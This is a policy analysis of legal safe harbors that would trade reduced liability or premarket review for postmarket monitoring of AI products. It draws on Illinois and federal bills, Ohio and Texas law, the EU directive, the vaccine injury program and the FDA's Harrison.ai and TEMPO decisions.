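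OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it, as Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. OpenAI argued that the bill reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" and backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety plans and would set up an incident reporting system. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, objected that SB 3444 offered nearly total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior of Drexel University noted that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on a company's state of mind.

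The bill never left committee. Its official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline three times before returning it to the Assignments Committee on May 22.

### The RISE Act and the price of discovering a fault

The RISE Act would cover injuries like the X-ray patient's. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in June 2025 as the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors its AI product makes while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

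An error includes failing at a task the developer presents the product as able to do, so a missed collapsed lung would probably count. The patient could still sue the radiologist. The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), stressed that the bill does not create "blanket immunity for AI" and leaves professionals responsible for their advice. That arrangement fits the X-ray tool badly because the tool determines which X-rays wait before any radiologist has looked at them. A patient might argue that no professional was using judgment when the error occurred.

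To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both up to date. The model card describes the product's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. The specification sets out the instructions that shape the product's behavior. The developer would also have to tell professionals about known limitations and failure modes. The developer could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. These terms are stricter than those in Illinois, and they continue to apply after release.

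The duty to update looks most like a monitoring condition. A developer has 30 days to revise its documents after it deploys a new version or "discovers a new and material failure mode". A developer that misses the deadline loses immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused.

Suppose the maker of the X-ray tool learns on March 1 that the tool's sensitivity is only 85% at hospitals with older scanners. The maker stays immune for every injury up to March 31. A patient injured after that could recover damages only by showing that the maker had not updated its documents and that an update would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the hospital would have switched the tool off.

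If the developer never looks for the fault, it never discovers it, and the 30 days never begin. A court might treat deliberate ignorance as recklessness, but probably not an ordinary failure to check. The clause therefore exposes a developer that counts misses at every hospital to a risk it could avoid by counting none. The drafters could remove much of this disincentive by starting the 30 days when the developer knew or should have known of the fault. They could also require the developer to look for faults.

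Not every proposal in Congress favors developers: the House Democrat's draft bill would make them easier to sue.

### Ohio's program defense and Texas's discovery defense

In 2018 Ohio adopted a safe harbor that depends on what a company does as well as what it publishes. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives a business an affirmative defense to tort claims that its poor security led to a data breach. To qualify, the business must "create, maintain, and comply with" a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as those of NIST, the federal standards institute. When the framework changes, the business has a year to update its program.

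The right scale for a program depends on the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data, the cost of security tools and the business's resources. An AI safe harbor could use a similar rule so that a small clinic could do less checking than a large hospital group. But the smallest sites, which already produce the fewest cases, would then produce even less data.

Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, a law firm's note to clients, warned that businesses might struggle to show that they qualify, because many of the frameworks have no standard certification process. A company might therefore fund a program for years and learn only during a lawsuit whether it has a defense. This uncertainty makes the protection less valuable to companies, so a legislature can ask for less monitoring in exchange.

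The Ohio law also lets a business qualify for the defense without reporting its security failures to anyone outside the company, and other businesses learn nothing from its program.

Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, protects companies from state enforcement, not from lawsuits by injured people. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), only the attorney general can bring an enforcement case, though licensing agencies can impose some follow-up sanctions. Civil penalties reach $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure, and continuing violations incur daily penalties. The law presumes, without conditions, that companies used reasonable care. This presumption probably makes little difference, because most of the law's bans, such as those on inciting self-harm or unlawfully discriminating, depend on what the company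 intended.

A second defense is more useful for designing a monitoring safe harbor. A company is not liable if it discovers a violation through feedback or testing, including "red-team" testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave. The defense also covers violations discovered through internal review if the company substantially follows a recognized risk management framework. The attorney general must in any case give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

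The Texas approach gives companies a better reason to look for faults than the RISE Act does, because finding one helps the company in Texas but starts a deadline under the RISE Act. But the Texas defense as worded does not require companies to tell anyone what they found. The attorney general can ask for a system's performance metrics and a high-level description of how the company monitors it, but only after receiving a complaint.

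### Europe holds makers liable for later faults

The European Union is extending product liability to software without offering a safe harbor for monitoring. Its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product however it is supplied, a question American courts have left open. It also treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

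Liability under the directive does not depend on fault, so a European patient in the X-ray case would have to show that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* says the new rules ease this burden but leave it with the injured person. The Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A single miss might not show that a tool with the promised 95% sensitivity is defective. A patient at a hospital where sensitivity had fallen to 85% would have a better case, but only with evidence of the decline.

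The rule on later faults matters most for monitoring. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It cannot use this defense if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided that the matter was within its control. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* explains that a manufacturer has control if it is able to supply updates itself or through someone else. (Product Law Perspective (2026) applies the same exception to a different defense, for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, but the directive ties it to the defense about later defects.)

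If an update could have kept the X-ray tool safe after the scanner changed, its maker therefore could not defend itself in Europe by showing that the tool worked well when the hospital bought it. An American maker with premarket approval could probably defeat a design claim on the same facts. Product Law Perspective adds that a company cannot limit or exclude its liability under the directive by contract.

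This gives European makers a strong reason to find faults early, because each fault they miss may lead to claims that they cannot defeat by proving they were careful. It gives them much less reason to share what they find. A single member state could not offer them protection from this liability in exchange for their data, because the directive bars member states from setting stricter or looser rules on matters it covers, according to the Council of the European Union's copy of the final text. Such a safe harbor would need new EU law.

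The EU could pass a new law on AI liability, but the current debate is about adding liability. The EU withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talked to Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. One gap is how to divide responsibility among the companies that build and supply an AI system. Lawmakers are split over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

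### Documents, programs or results

The quality of the data depends less on the form of protection than on what a developer must do to qualify for it. SB 3444 and the RISE Act require documents, and Ohio requires a program. None of them requires results that an outsider could use to calculate a failure rate.

Courts can check a publication condition quickly because they need only the documents and their dates, but a developer can meet it without learning anything new about its product. A program condition requires real work, but that work may not detect some kinds of error. For example, a written program might have a hospital check only the X-rays that the AI flagged, so it would never find a case the AI missed.

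A results condition would require the developer to report figures by a fixed date. For the X-ray tool, these would be the numbers of X-rays, true cases and misses at each hospital. The developer would also have to explain how each hospital established the true answers and chose which unflagged X-rays to check.

The developer should earn its protection by delivering complete figures, even if they are poor. If low sensitivity ended the protection, developers with the worst tools would have the most to gain from checking badly. Poor figures still need consequences, or a developer could report 85% sensitivity every year, do nothing and remain protected. The RISE Act's 30-day deadline would work better here. It could start when the tool's misses at a hospital passed a set threshold, and the developer would then have to warn the hospital or correct the fault within 30 days to keep its protection.

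Developers would object that they depend on hospitals for the true answers. One solution is to grant protection site by site. If a hospital did not supply its figures, the developer would lose its defense only against claims from that hospital. The developer could also make data sharing a condition of sale.

The parties could also argue in court, years later, about whether the figures were complete. An affirmative defense would put the burden of proof on the developer, which is fair because the developer holds most of the records, but it would leave the developer with the same uncertainty that Ohio businesses face. A regulator could reduce that uncertainty by checking each year's figures as they arrived and issuing a certificate for each hospital. Courts would accept the certificate unless the patient showed that the figures were false or incomplete. The regulator would need enough staff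 to examine the figures, because if it certified whatever it received, developers would again earn protection just by filing documents.

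## Checking that developers would join and still take care

A voluntary safe harbor yields data only from developers who find joining worthwhile. A developer has a financial reason to join when the liability the shield removes exceeds the cost of monitoring plus the new exposure its reports create. That exposure includes lawsuits from patients who learn from the reports that the tool failed them, refunds to dissatisfied hospitals, and the cost of any resulting investigation.

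Suppose the developer of the hypothetical X-ray tool expects to pay $2 million a year in claims. A shield would remove 60% of that, and the developer would pay for full checking at all 100 hospitals.

| Invented example: one year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Liability removed (60% of $2 million) | $1.2 million |
| Monitoring (100 hospitals at $8,000 each) | $0.8 million |
| New exposure at which joining stops paying | $0.4 million |

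The developer joins only if its reports create less than $0.4 million of new exposure. If the shield also covers claims prompted by the reports, the developer pays only 40% of them, so it would join as long as those claims total less than $1 million.

The developer could easily face more than that. The tool misses about 600 collapsed lungs a year, and without full checking, staff report only about 60 of them. If the $2 million in claims comes from those 60 misses, each costs the developer about $33,000 on average. Full checking would reveal the other 540, and if 30 of those patients brought similar claims, joining would no longer pay. So developers will care a lot about whether patients can use the reports in court.

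### Who joins first

A developer with high expected claims has the most to gain. With $5 million in claims, the same shield would save $3 million. With $1 million in claims, it would save $0.6 million, less than the cost of monitoring, so the developer would not join even if its reports created no new exposure.

A developer may face high claims because its tool is bad, or because a good tool does dangerous work. Either way, data from these developers would cover many of the places where patients are being hurt, but would make AI tools in general look worse than they are. One company's data could be skewed in the same way if protection is granted hospital by hospital. If claims rise in proportion to the cases a tool misses, protection saves the developer about $30,000 a year at each of the ten hospitals where the tool does worse and $10,000 at each of the others. A developer that suspected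 where its tool did worse might enroll only those ten hospitals. It would then publish a sensitivity of 85%, although the tool's sensitivity across all 100 hospitals is 94%.

Developers that already monitor well would also join early, because joining would cost them little extra. Outsiders would gain figures these companies had kept private, but the companies would do hardly any new monitoring, and patients would still lose 60% of their claims. The published failure rates would probably be lower than those of the market as a whole.

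The developer least likely to join has poor monitoring and few claims against it, perhaps because nobody notices its tool's misses. Under a voluntary safe harbor, regulators would know least about such a developer's tool, so they would still need the power to order monitoring.

### How a shield weakens care

The economist Steven Shavell worked out when lawsuits make companies careful enough. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, which a journal published in 1984, considers a company that spends an amount *x* on care. Spending more lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), which would cause harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimizes the total cost of care and expected harm:

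*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

The company minimizes a different sum:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *q* is the probability that someone sues after an accident, and *y* is the value of the company's assets. The company pays only if someone sues, and it cannot pay more than it has. If some victims never sue, or the harm exceeds the company's assets, the company spends too little on care.

A 60% shield cuts the company's expected liability to 40 cents per dollar of claims, so the company will spend another dollar on safety only if doing so prevents at least $2.50 in claims.

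Suppose the maker of the X-ray tool could raise sensitivity at the ten bad hospitals to 95% by retraining it on images from older scanners, at a cost of $200,000 a year. The tool would miss 100 fewer collapsed lungs a year, a sixth of the total, and claims would fall by about $333,000. Retraining would pay for itself if there were no shield. But the shield would reduce the developer's savings on claims to $133,000, which is less than the cost of retraining, so the developer would have no financial reason to do it.

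Without monitoring, though, the developer might never have learned that those hospitals had a problem. Legal protection that depends only on reporting can therefore leave a developer aware of a fault but with little reason to fix it.

The shield also attracts developers for whom lawsuits are a real cost, and those are the ones whose care depends most on liability.

### Putting back some of the incentive

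Shavell's model also includes a regulator, who cannot see how much risk each company creates and so sets one standard for all. Companies with below-average risk then spend too much on care, and those with above-average risk spend too little. Regulation still does better than liability if victims rarely sue, if companies cannot pay for the harm they cause, or if companies pose similar risks. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) adds administrative cost as a further consideration.

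In the model, combining a regulatory standard with liability works best as long as lawsuits remain a strong enough threat. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier companies to exceed it. If lawsuits are too weak to do that, companies will take only as much care as the standard requires, so a legislature that weakens liability should expect to need a stricter standard.

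The standard for the X-ray tool could be a floor of 90% sensitivity at every hospital. If the tool fell below it, the developer would have a deadline for correcting the fault. Raising the ten bad hospitals from 85% to 90% would prevent 50 misses a year. Raising them to 95% would prevent another 50 and save about $167,000 in claims. With a 60% shield, the developer keeps about $67,000 of that saving, so it would make the further improvement only if it cost less than that.

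The share of damages that the developer still pays could also depend on when the injury happened. Suppose the shield removed 60% of damages for injuries that happened before the developer knew of a fault or within 30 days of finding it, and nothing after that. Ignoring the older scanners would cost the developer the full $333,000 a year, so it would pay $200,000 to retrain the tool. This rule would do less to encourage care before release, because the developer would still get a discount on early injuries that better testing could have prevented.

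### What a report should be worth

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied people who report their own harmful acts to an authority. They found that self-reporting saves enforcement resources, because the authority does not have to detect those who report. It also reduces risk, because people who report face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

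Reporting need not weaken care if the penalty for a reported act is close to what the person would have expected to pay by staying silent. In the X-ray example, a miss has about a one in ten chance of coming to light and then costs the developer about $33,000, so its expected cost is about $3,300. Charging slightly less than $3,300 for each reported miss would make reporting worthwhile while keeping almost all of the incentive to prevent misses. If reports prompted no new claims, a 60% shield would cut the expected cost of a miss to about $1,300, a much larger discount than the developer needs to report a miss it already knows about.

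The developer does not know about most of its misses, however, and has to spend $0.8 million a year to find them. That cost is the best argument for a bigger reward, but a fixed payment toward monitoring would cover it without lowering what the developer pays for each miss, so it would reduce care less than a percentage off damages would.

### What lawsuits bring to light

Lawsuits produce safety information too, and a shield would cut off some of it. During the stage called discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. A patient's lawyers could obtain the developer's complaint logs, its unpublished tests and any emails in which engineers worried about older scanners. A monitoring report contains only what the rules require, and the people who wrote them may not have anticipated problems with older scanners.

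In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) argues that this matters most before a working system of postmarket surveillance exists. At that stage, regulators do not know enough to write good rules, but they can learn about the risks from lawsuits by injured people. Sharkey compares AI with hydraulic fracturing, whose risks to groundwater were poorly understood when it began. Drugs raise a similar problem even after clinical trials, because more people, and a wider variety of them, take a drug once it is on sale. If the manufacturer learns of a new risk and does not report it to the FDA, Sharkey wants lawsuits to be available to force disclosure.

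Liability insurers also collect information about risk from many policyholders and can coach them on reducing it. The threat of lawsuits gives insurers a financial reason to do this. A safe harbor that removed most of a developer's liability would give its insurer less reason to examine the product closely.

A single lawsuit can expose a kind of fault that monitoring would overlook. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, one of the cases Stanford HAI describes, the plaintiffs claimed that a drug-management program's confusing interface led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. Counting wrong predictions would not reveal that fault. Supporters of a safe harbor can reply that lawsuits have revealed little about AI so far because there have been so few, as the small number of decisions Stanford HAI found suggests. But the number may grow as more hospitals use these tools, so a permanent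 shield based on today's small number could later block many useful lawsuits.

Another reply is that many settlements are confidential, so the public learns little even from successful lawsuits. This is harder to test because Stanford HAI counted court decisions, which leave out claims that settled earlier, so its figures don't show how many AI settlements there have been or how many were secret. Secrecy would weaken lawsuits as a source of public data, but the company and its insurer would still learn what the fault had cost them and might fix it.

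Monitoring is better at measuring how often a tool fails, while discovery is better at showing why it failed and what the company knew. A safe harbor could preserve some of both kinds of information by adapting Sharkey's proposal for federal preemption, under which a lawsuit goes ahead if it presents evidence of a risk that the FDA has not yet considered. The shield would cover only faults that the developer had already reported, so a patient injured by an unreported fault could sue for full damages, with full discovery. To address the transition that worries Sharkey, the shield could begin only after a developer had delivered its first year of complete figures.

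### The vaccine program of 1986

The closest American precedent is the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which combined limits on lawsuits, mandatory reporting of adverse events and no-fault compensation. Congress feared that lawsuits would drive manufacturers out of the market and cause vaccine shortages, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains.

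People who believe a covered vaccine injured them must normally petition a federal court before they can seek more than $1,000 in a lawsuit against the manufacturer or whoever gave the vaccine. A court officer called a special master decides whether to compensate them. If they accept an award, they give up the right to sue over the same injury. People who reject the decision can sue, but the Act generally bars claims for unavoidable side effects. A tax of $0.75 on each dose pays for the awards.

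The Act is no evidence of whether companies would join a voluntary safe harbor, because it automatically covers the makers of all listed vaccines. It is also only weak evidence of whether legal protection makes companies less careful when their products get little review before sale, because vaccine makers must still get FDA approval based on clinical trials.

The Act does show what kind of data such an arrangement can produce. *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* (Rizek, 2025) says that it led to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). VAERS is a passive system, meaning it relies on people to report problems. *Anaphylactic Reactions to COVID-19 Vaccines* acknowledges that such systems probably miss cases, but notes that VAERS has detected severe allergic reactions and the nerve disorder Guillain-Barré syndrome about as well as other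 systems.

Individual reports can be poor. *Post-licensure safety surveillance of 9-valent human papillomavirus vaccine* examined 42 VAERS reports of possible Guillain-Barré syndrome, and 28 either contained too little information or did not fit the definition of the disease. In October 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), under the vaccine skeptic Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects, according to *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026). Forty years after the Act, HHS evidently does not think a legal duty brings in enough reports.

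The compensation program is a second source of data. It has a good denominator, the number of doses distributed, but often no reliable answer about cause. HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026), from the HHS agency that helps run the program, counts 11,050 compensated petitions among those filed from 2006 to 2024, when manufacturers distributed about 5.65 billion doses. That is about two awards per million doses, although HRSA's summary rounds it to one. In about 60% of awards, the parties settled without HHS concluding that the vaccine had caused the injury. A fund that pays injured people quickly and generously will tend to have this problem, because finding the true cause takes time and leads to more refusals.

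### What injured people received

For many injured people, the vaccine program is easier than a lawsuit. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. If their injury is on an official list and began within the listed period, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it. The program also usually pays their lawyers, even if they lose.

By August 2026 the program had compensated 13,310 petitions and dismissed 13,360. Recent petitioners have done much better. About 85% of the 1,713 petitions decided from June 2024 to November 2025 ended in compensation, according to *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025).

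The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has been much slower than Congress intended. Special masters are supposed to decide cases within 240 days, but HRSA says the average is two to three years. The law allows only eight special masters, and more than 3,400 petitions were waiting in September 2025. The statute also limits awards. It sets the payment to a family for a death at $250,000 and bars punitive damages.

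Petitioners to the vaccine injury program may leave it and sue after waiting 240 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes hundreds of people who sued Merck over its Gardasil vaccine, most of them after going through the program. One lawyer filed and then withdrew about 320 petitions. Developers deciding whether to join an AI safe harbor would have to allow for claimants leaving and suing in the same way, which would make the legal protection less valuable.

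People injured by COVID-19 vaccines have to use a different federal program, and very few have received anything. By June 2026 it had decided 8,004 claims, found 149 eligible and paid 90, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Many of the denials may have been correct, and some claimants did not submit the required medical records. But setting up a fund does not guarantee that injured people will get much in return for losing the right to sue.

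A fund for the invented X-ray tool would need $1.2 million a year to replace the compensation patients lose under the shield. The 100 hospitals take a million X-rays a year, so that is $1.20 per X-ray. If the developer paid the full fee, it would lose everything it saved by joining and have no reason to join, so hospitals, insurers or taxpayers would have to pay at least part. A flat fee would also cost the same however many collapsed lungs the tool missed, so it would not restore the developer's incentive to take care.

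Patients would also need to know they had a claim. People usually know they have had a vaccine, but an X-ray patient may never learn that software sorted the queue. A fair fund would require hospitals to tell patients when checking confirms a miss that may have harmed them. The fund would then receive many more claims than the courts do now. If patients claimed for all 600 misses, $1.2 million would pay $2,000 each.

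## Deciding how much premarket review to give up

A government can also reward monitoring by requiring less evidence before a company sells a product. Patients keep their right to sue, so they don't need a compensation fund, but they use the product before anyone outside the company has examined it.

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes AI for reading medical images, asked the FDA for a trade of this kind. The FDA refused on April 1, 2026, but while considering the request it opened a small pilot that lets some companies sell first and collect the evidence afterwards.

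### What Harrison.ai asked for

The petition covered four kinds of radiology software. Detection software marks suspicious areas on an image, diagnostic software scores a finding that the radiologist has picked out, and a third kind does both. Triage software, like the hypothetical X-ray tool, flags urgent images so someone reads them sooner. All four are Class II devices, the middle tier of risk, and need 510(k) clearance.

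Federal law lets the FDA exempt a Class II device if it decides that 510(k) review is unnecessary to assure safety and effectiveness. Under Harrison.ai's conditions, set out in an FDA notice (2025), a company would have needed at least one earlier clearance to qualify. A triage clearance would have exempted only the company's later triage products, while a clearance for any of the other three kinds would have exempted later products of all three. The company would also have had to carry out a plan for monitoring the product after sale. The American College of Radiology (2026), a professional association, listed further duties in its comments to the FDA. Users would have had to be able to export the AI's results, and the company could have sold only to sites that trained their staff on the device. Existing rules on quality systems and registration would have stayed in force.

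Under these terms, a company that already had FDA clearance for a triage tool for bleeding on brain scans could have sold the hypothetical X-ray tool without any FDA review.

The first Trump administration proposed something similar for AI software in January 2021. The Biden administration dropped the proposal after finding no evidence that the health department had consulted the FDA, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*.

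This time the FDA faced a deadline, because the law treats such a petition as granted if the agency does not respond within 180 days. The FDA responded about three weeks before the deadline. A legislature designing a safe harbor should probably avoid this rule, since a staff shortage at the agency could be enough to remove a safety check.

### The case for faster access

Harrison.ai argues that American patients are missing out on AI that radiologists elsewhere already use. In its petition to the FDA, the company described an "innovation gap" between the United States and Europe, Carey reports in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. It said manufacturers often offer Americans a cut-down product because they seek clearance for only a few narrow tasks. After the FDA denied the petition, the company replied in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, which describes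 software that checks an image for more than 100 findings at once. The company adds that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, and that AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks.

If the X-ray tool works, delay harms patients, because those with collapsed lungs wait in the ordinary queue during every month of review. But Harrison.ai's figures show only that AI is scarce in American radiology, not that patients do worse without it. Very few AI devices have a registered trial that measures patients' health directly.

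The company may be able to supply some of the missing evidence. It says that more than 1,000 sites in over 40 countries use its products, and it wants the FDA to accept more data from abroad. Accepting more foreign data seems better than granting the exemption, because the FDA could examine deployment data before American sales began. It would still have to check whether the foreign patients and scanners resembled American ones.

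### What the radiologists' groups wanted

The American College of Radiology neither endorsed the petition nor asked the FDA to reject it. Its members worried that an exemption would shift the work of assuring safety onto hospitals and radiologists, who receive no dedicated payment for testing or monitoring AI. Large institutions might be able to do this work, but small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. Some members also wondered whether courts would expect more of doctors who used an exempt device, even though an exemption does not directly change liability law.

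The college was also concerned that exempt devices would not have 510(k) summaries, the main public source of information about how cleared devices perform. Researchers have used those summaries to show how thin the premarket evidence is. If manufacturers had kept their monitoring results private, the exemption would have left hospitals knowing less than they do now. The college therefore asked for public summaries of each device's performance, its monitoring plan and the results. It also wanted manufacturers and hospitals to join an independent national registry. The college runs one and so stood to gain, but the case for having an outsider compare sites does not depend on who runs the registry.

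The college also noted that a company could game the rules by seeking clearance for a simple product only to exempt a harder one later. To prevent this, it suggested requiring the earlier clearance to match the new product's type, technology and kind of image. For example, experience with chest CT could count toward a tool for abdominal CT, but experience with flat chest X-rays could not count toward one for three-dimensional CT.

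The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the exemption. It warned that radiology AI can fail silently, by missing a finding or delaying a diagnosis, and that monitoring after sale is still underdeveloped. It said that without premarket review there would be "essentially no systematic checkpoint" for safety. RSNA wanted stronger, mandatory change control plans and a system for both vendors and users to report problems to the FDA.

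RSNA also wrote that many radiology practices find that AI performs worse than expected on their own patients. It offered this as a reason for caution, but many of those practices were presumably using FDA-cleared products. If so, premarket review did not prevent the problem, and keeping it would not be enough to solve it.

### Testing the FDA's reasons

Most of the 48 comments opposed the petition, and the FDA turned it down in a 16-page letter. Aguilar (2026) pointed out in *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* that the refusal came from an administration that wanted fewer barriers for health AI.

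Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA looked at all the devices it had cleared over several years in one category of detection or diagnostic software. The agency had put every one of those submissions on hold, stopping the review until the company supplied what was missing. In each case the reasons included deficiencies in the performance testing or its results. Many of the companies had already obtained authorization for a similar device.

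Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the same figure. It argues that if every submission fails at first, even those from experienced companies, the FDA's expectations need a closer look. (The company writes that testing was a reason in "most cases", while Carey writes "each case".) The figure alone cannot settle this, because it doesn't show how often a hold led a company to change its software or run a new study, and how often the company only had to explain its methods better. Either way, the figure weakens the petition, which assumed that a company with one clearance knows how to test the next product properly. Even on Harrison.ai's reading, experienced companies had not learned what the FDA would accept.

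The FDA also argued that one clearance does not prove a company's general competence, because clearance does not certify the company's methods and the company may not use them again. This objection is strongest where the petition treated different tasks as interchangeable. Testing whether software finds a lump takes different methods from testing whether it correctly scores a lump that a doctor has already found. The objection is weaker against the college's version, which would require the old and new products to be much alike.

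When a change makes a device less safe, the FDA's criteria let it consider whether users would readily notice "before causing harm". Harrison.ai said radiologists would, because they look at the images themselves. The FDA replied that nobody may know the true diagnosis until after the AI has contributed to a mistake. On a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often cannot tell a correct flag from a false one without a biopsy.

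The hypothetical X-ray tool is a harder test of this argument, because a radiologist eventually reads every X-ray and can usually see a collapsed lung. But by then the patient may have been harmed by waiting for hours. So the FDA's point holds even for a tool whose errors are fairly easy to find.

Harrison.ai had also pointed to the small number of adverse events linked to these devices. As Aguilar reports, the FDA answered that performance failures such as false positives are not recorded as adverse events. The American College of Radiology explained in its comments that this is because a radiologist who disagrees with the AI rarely stops work to report it, and more often just writes down their own reading.

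That answer rebuts Harrison.ai's evidence but not its proposal, since a good monitoring plan would count false positives and misses whether or not anyone reported them. It also creates a problem for the FDA, which relies on adverse event reports for both exempt and cleared devices. If the reports don't capture the errors of exempt devices, they don't capture those of cleared devices either. The agency added that its own review may partly explain the low number of recalls and adverse events. That is plausible, but the evidence on recalls is too weak to confirm it.

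The FDA's objection to the monitoring plans matters most for anyone designing a safe harbor. Under the petition, each company would have assessed its own device's risk and decided how much monitoring was enough, and the FDA would have had no way to evaluate the individual plans. A company could have met the condition with a plan that didn't include checking for cases its device missed.

A designer could fix this by requiring the regulator to approve each plan before sale, or by writing one standard plan for each type of device. Approving each plan would bring back some of the work the exemption was meant to save. A standard plan would take less work per device and make results easier to compare across companies.

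According to Al-Faruque (2026) in *This Week at FDA*, the FDA also argued that it could not legally grant the exemption. Harrison.ai had claimed that existing law was sufficient, because the FDA had granted partial exemptions in 2018 and can require monitoring as a special control. As long as the FDA holds its view, a company that wants this trade will probably need Congress to change the law. The agency suggested change control plans instead, but Harrison.ai replied that these do not lower the evidence requirements for a new multi-finding product.

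### TEMPO, a waiver with an end date

The FDA's TEMPO pilot works alongside ACCESS, a new Medicare payment model that ties payment for managing chronic illness to patients' results. In the pilot's founding notice, *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), the FDA offers to use enforcement discretion for devices that it has not authorized for this use. In return, companies must collect data on how the devices perform, share it with the FDA, and use it to apply for authorization.

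An eligible device must support clinician-supervised outpatient treatment for conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic pain, depression or anxiety. It must not present a potential for serious risk to patients. The manufacturer must be based in the United States, but according to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a company can meet this test with a US legal entity, a US tax number and records kept at a registered US facility.

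| | Harrison.ai's petition | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Four kinds of radiology software | Digital devices for some chronic conditions, without potential for serious risk |
| Number of companies | Any with a qualifying clearance | Up to about ten in each of four areas |
| Who judges the monitoring plan | The company | The FDA, when it selects participants |
| FDA review of the product | None | Expected later, using data from the pilot |

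TEMPO avoids the main fault the FDA found in the petition. The agency asks candidates for a monitoring plan, performance goals, a statistical analysis plan and a schedule of interim reports, perhaps every six months, and can consider them all before admitting a company. The waiver is supposed to end in an application for authorization, so a company that collects poor data also hurts its own chances of authorization.

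The arrangement is weaker on patient consent, because companies may ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics boards, which normally protect people in studies of unauthorized devices. The FDA decides this for each device. When it announced the first participant, it named premarket authorization and investigational device requirements as examples of what it would not enforce, but did not make clear whether it had also waived the consent rules. State law generally still requires clinicians to get a patient's consent to treatment, but it may not require them to say that the FDA has not evaluated the device. A waiver should at least require that disclosure, since patients bear the risk of producing the data.

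On July 22, the FDA (2026) announced the first participant, Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors. Dexcom's program combines glucose readings with AI-generated advice to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. Three more companies had joined by August 21, and two of the four use generative AI, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

One of these is Cadence, whose software helps clinicians start and adjust medication for high blood pressure. Cadence says the software works within preset eligibility criteria and safety checks. The other is Limbic, whose AI voice agent delivers 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone to people with depression or anxiety. A clinician remains responsible for each patient, receives safety alerts during treatment and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected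 to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*.

The FDA classes therapy for depression and changes to blood pressure drugs as free of serious risk, apparently because use is supervised and the companies exclude some patients. MedTech Dive reports that the fourth participant, SonderMind, has an app for depression and anxiety that is not meant for people who are suicidal, manic or psychotic. If the FDA is relying on these safeguards, the monitoring should also check whether clinicians respond to alerts and whether excluded patients are using the device anyway, because outcome scores alone would not show either.

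The pilot is too young to have produced much evidence. ACCESS began in July 2026, and Limbic's service started rolling out on August 27, according to City AM. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for these uses.

The results may be hard to interpret because depression and blood pressure often improve without any device, and the FDA has asked for performance goals but has not said that companies must include a comparison group. Medicare plans to publish outcomes for each organization in ACCESS, adjusted for how sick its patients were. These figures could allow a rough comparison between organizations that use a TEMPO device and those that do not, although the organizations will also differ in other ways.

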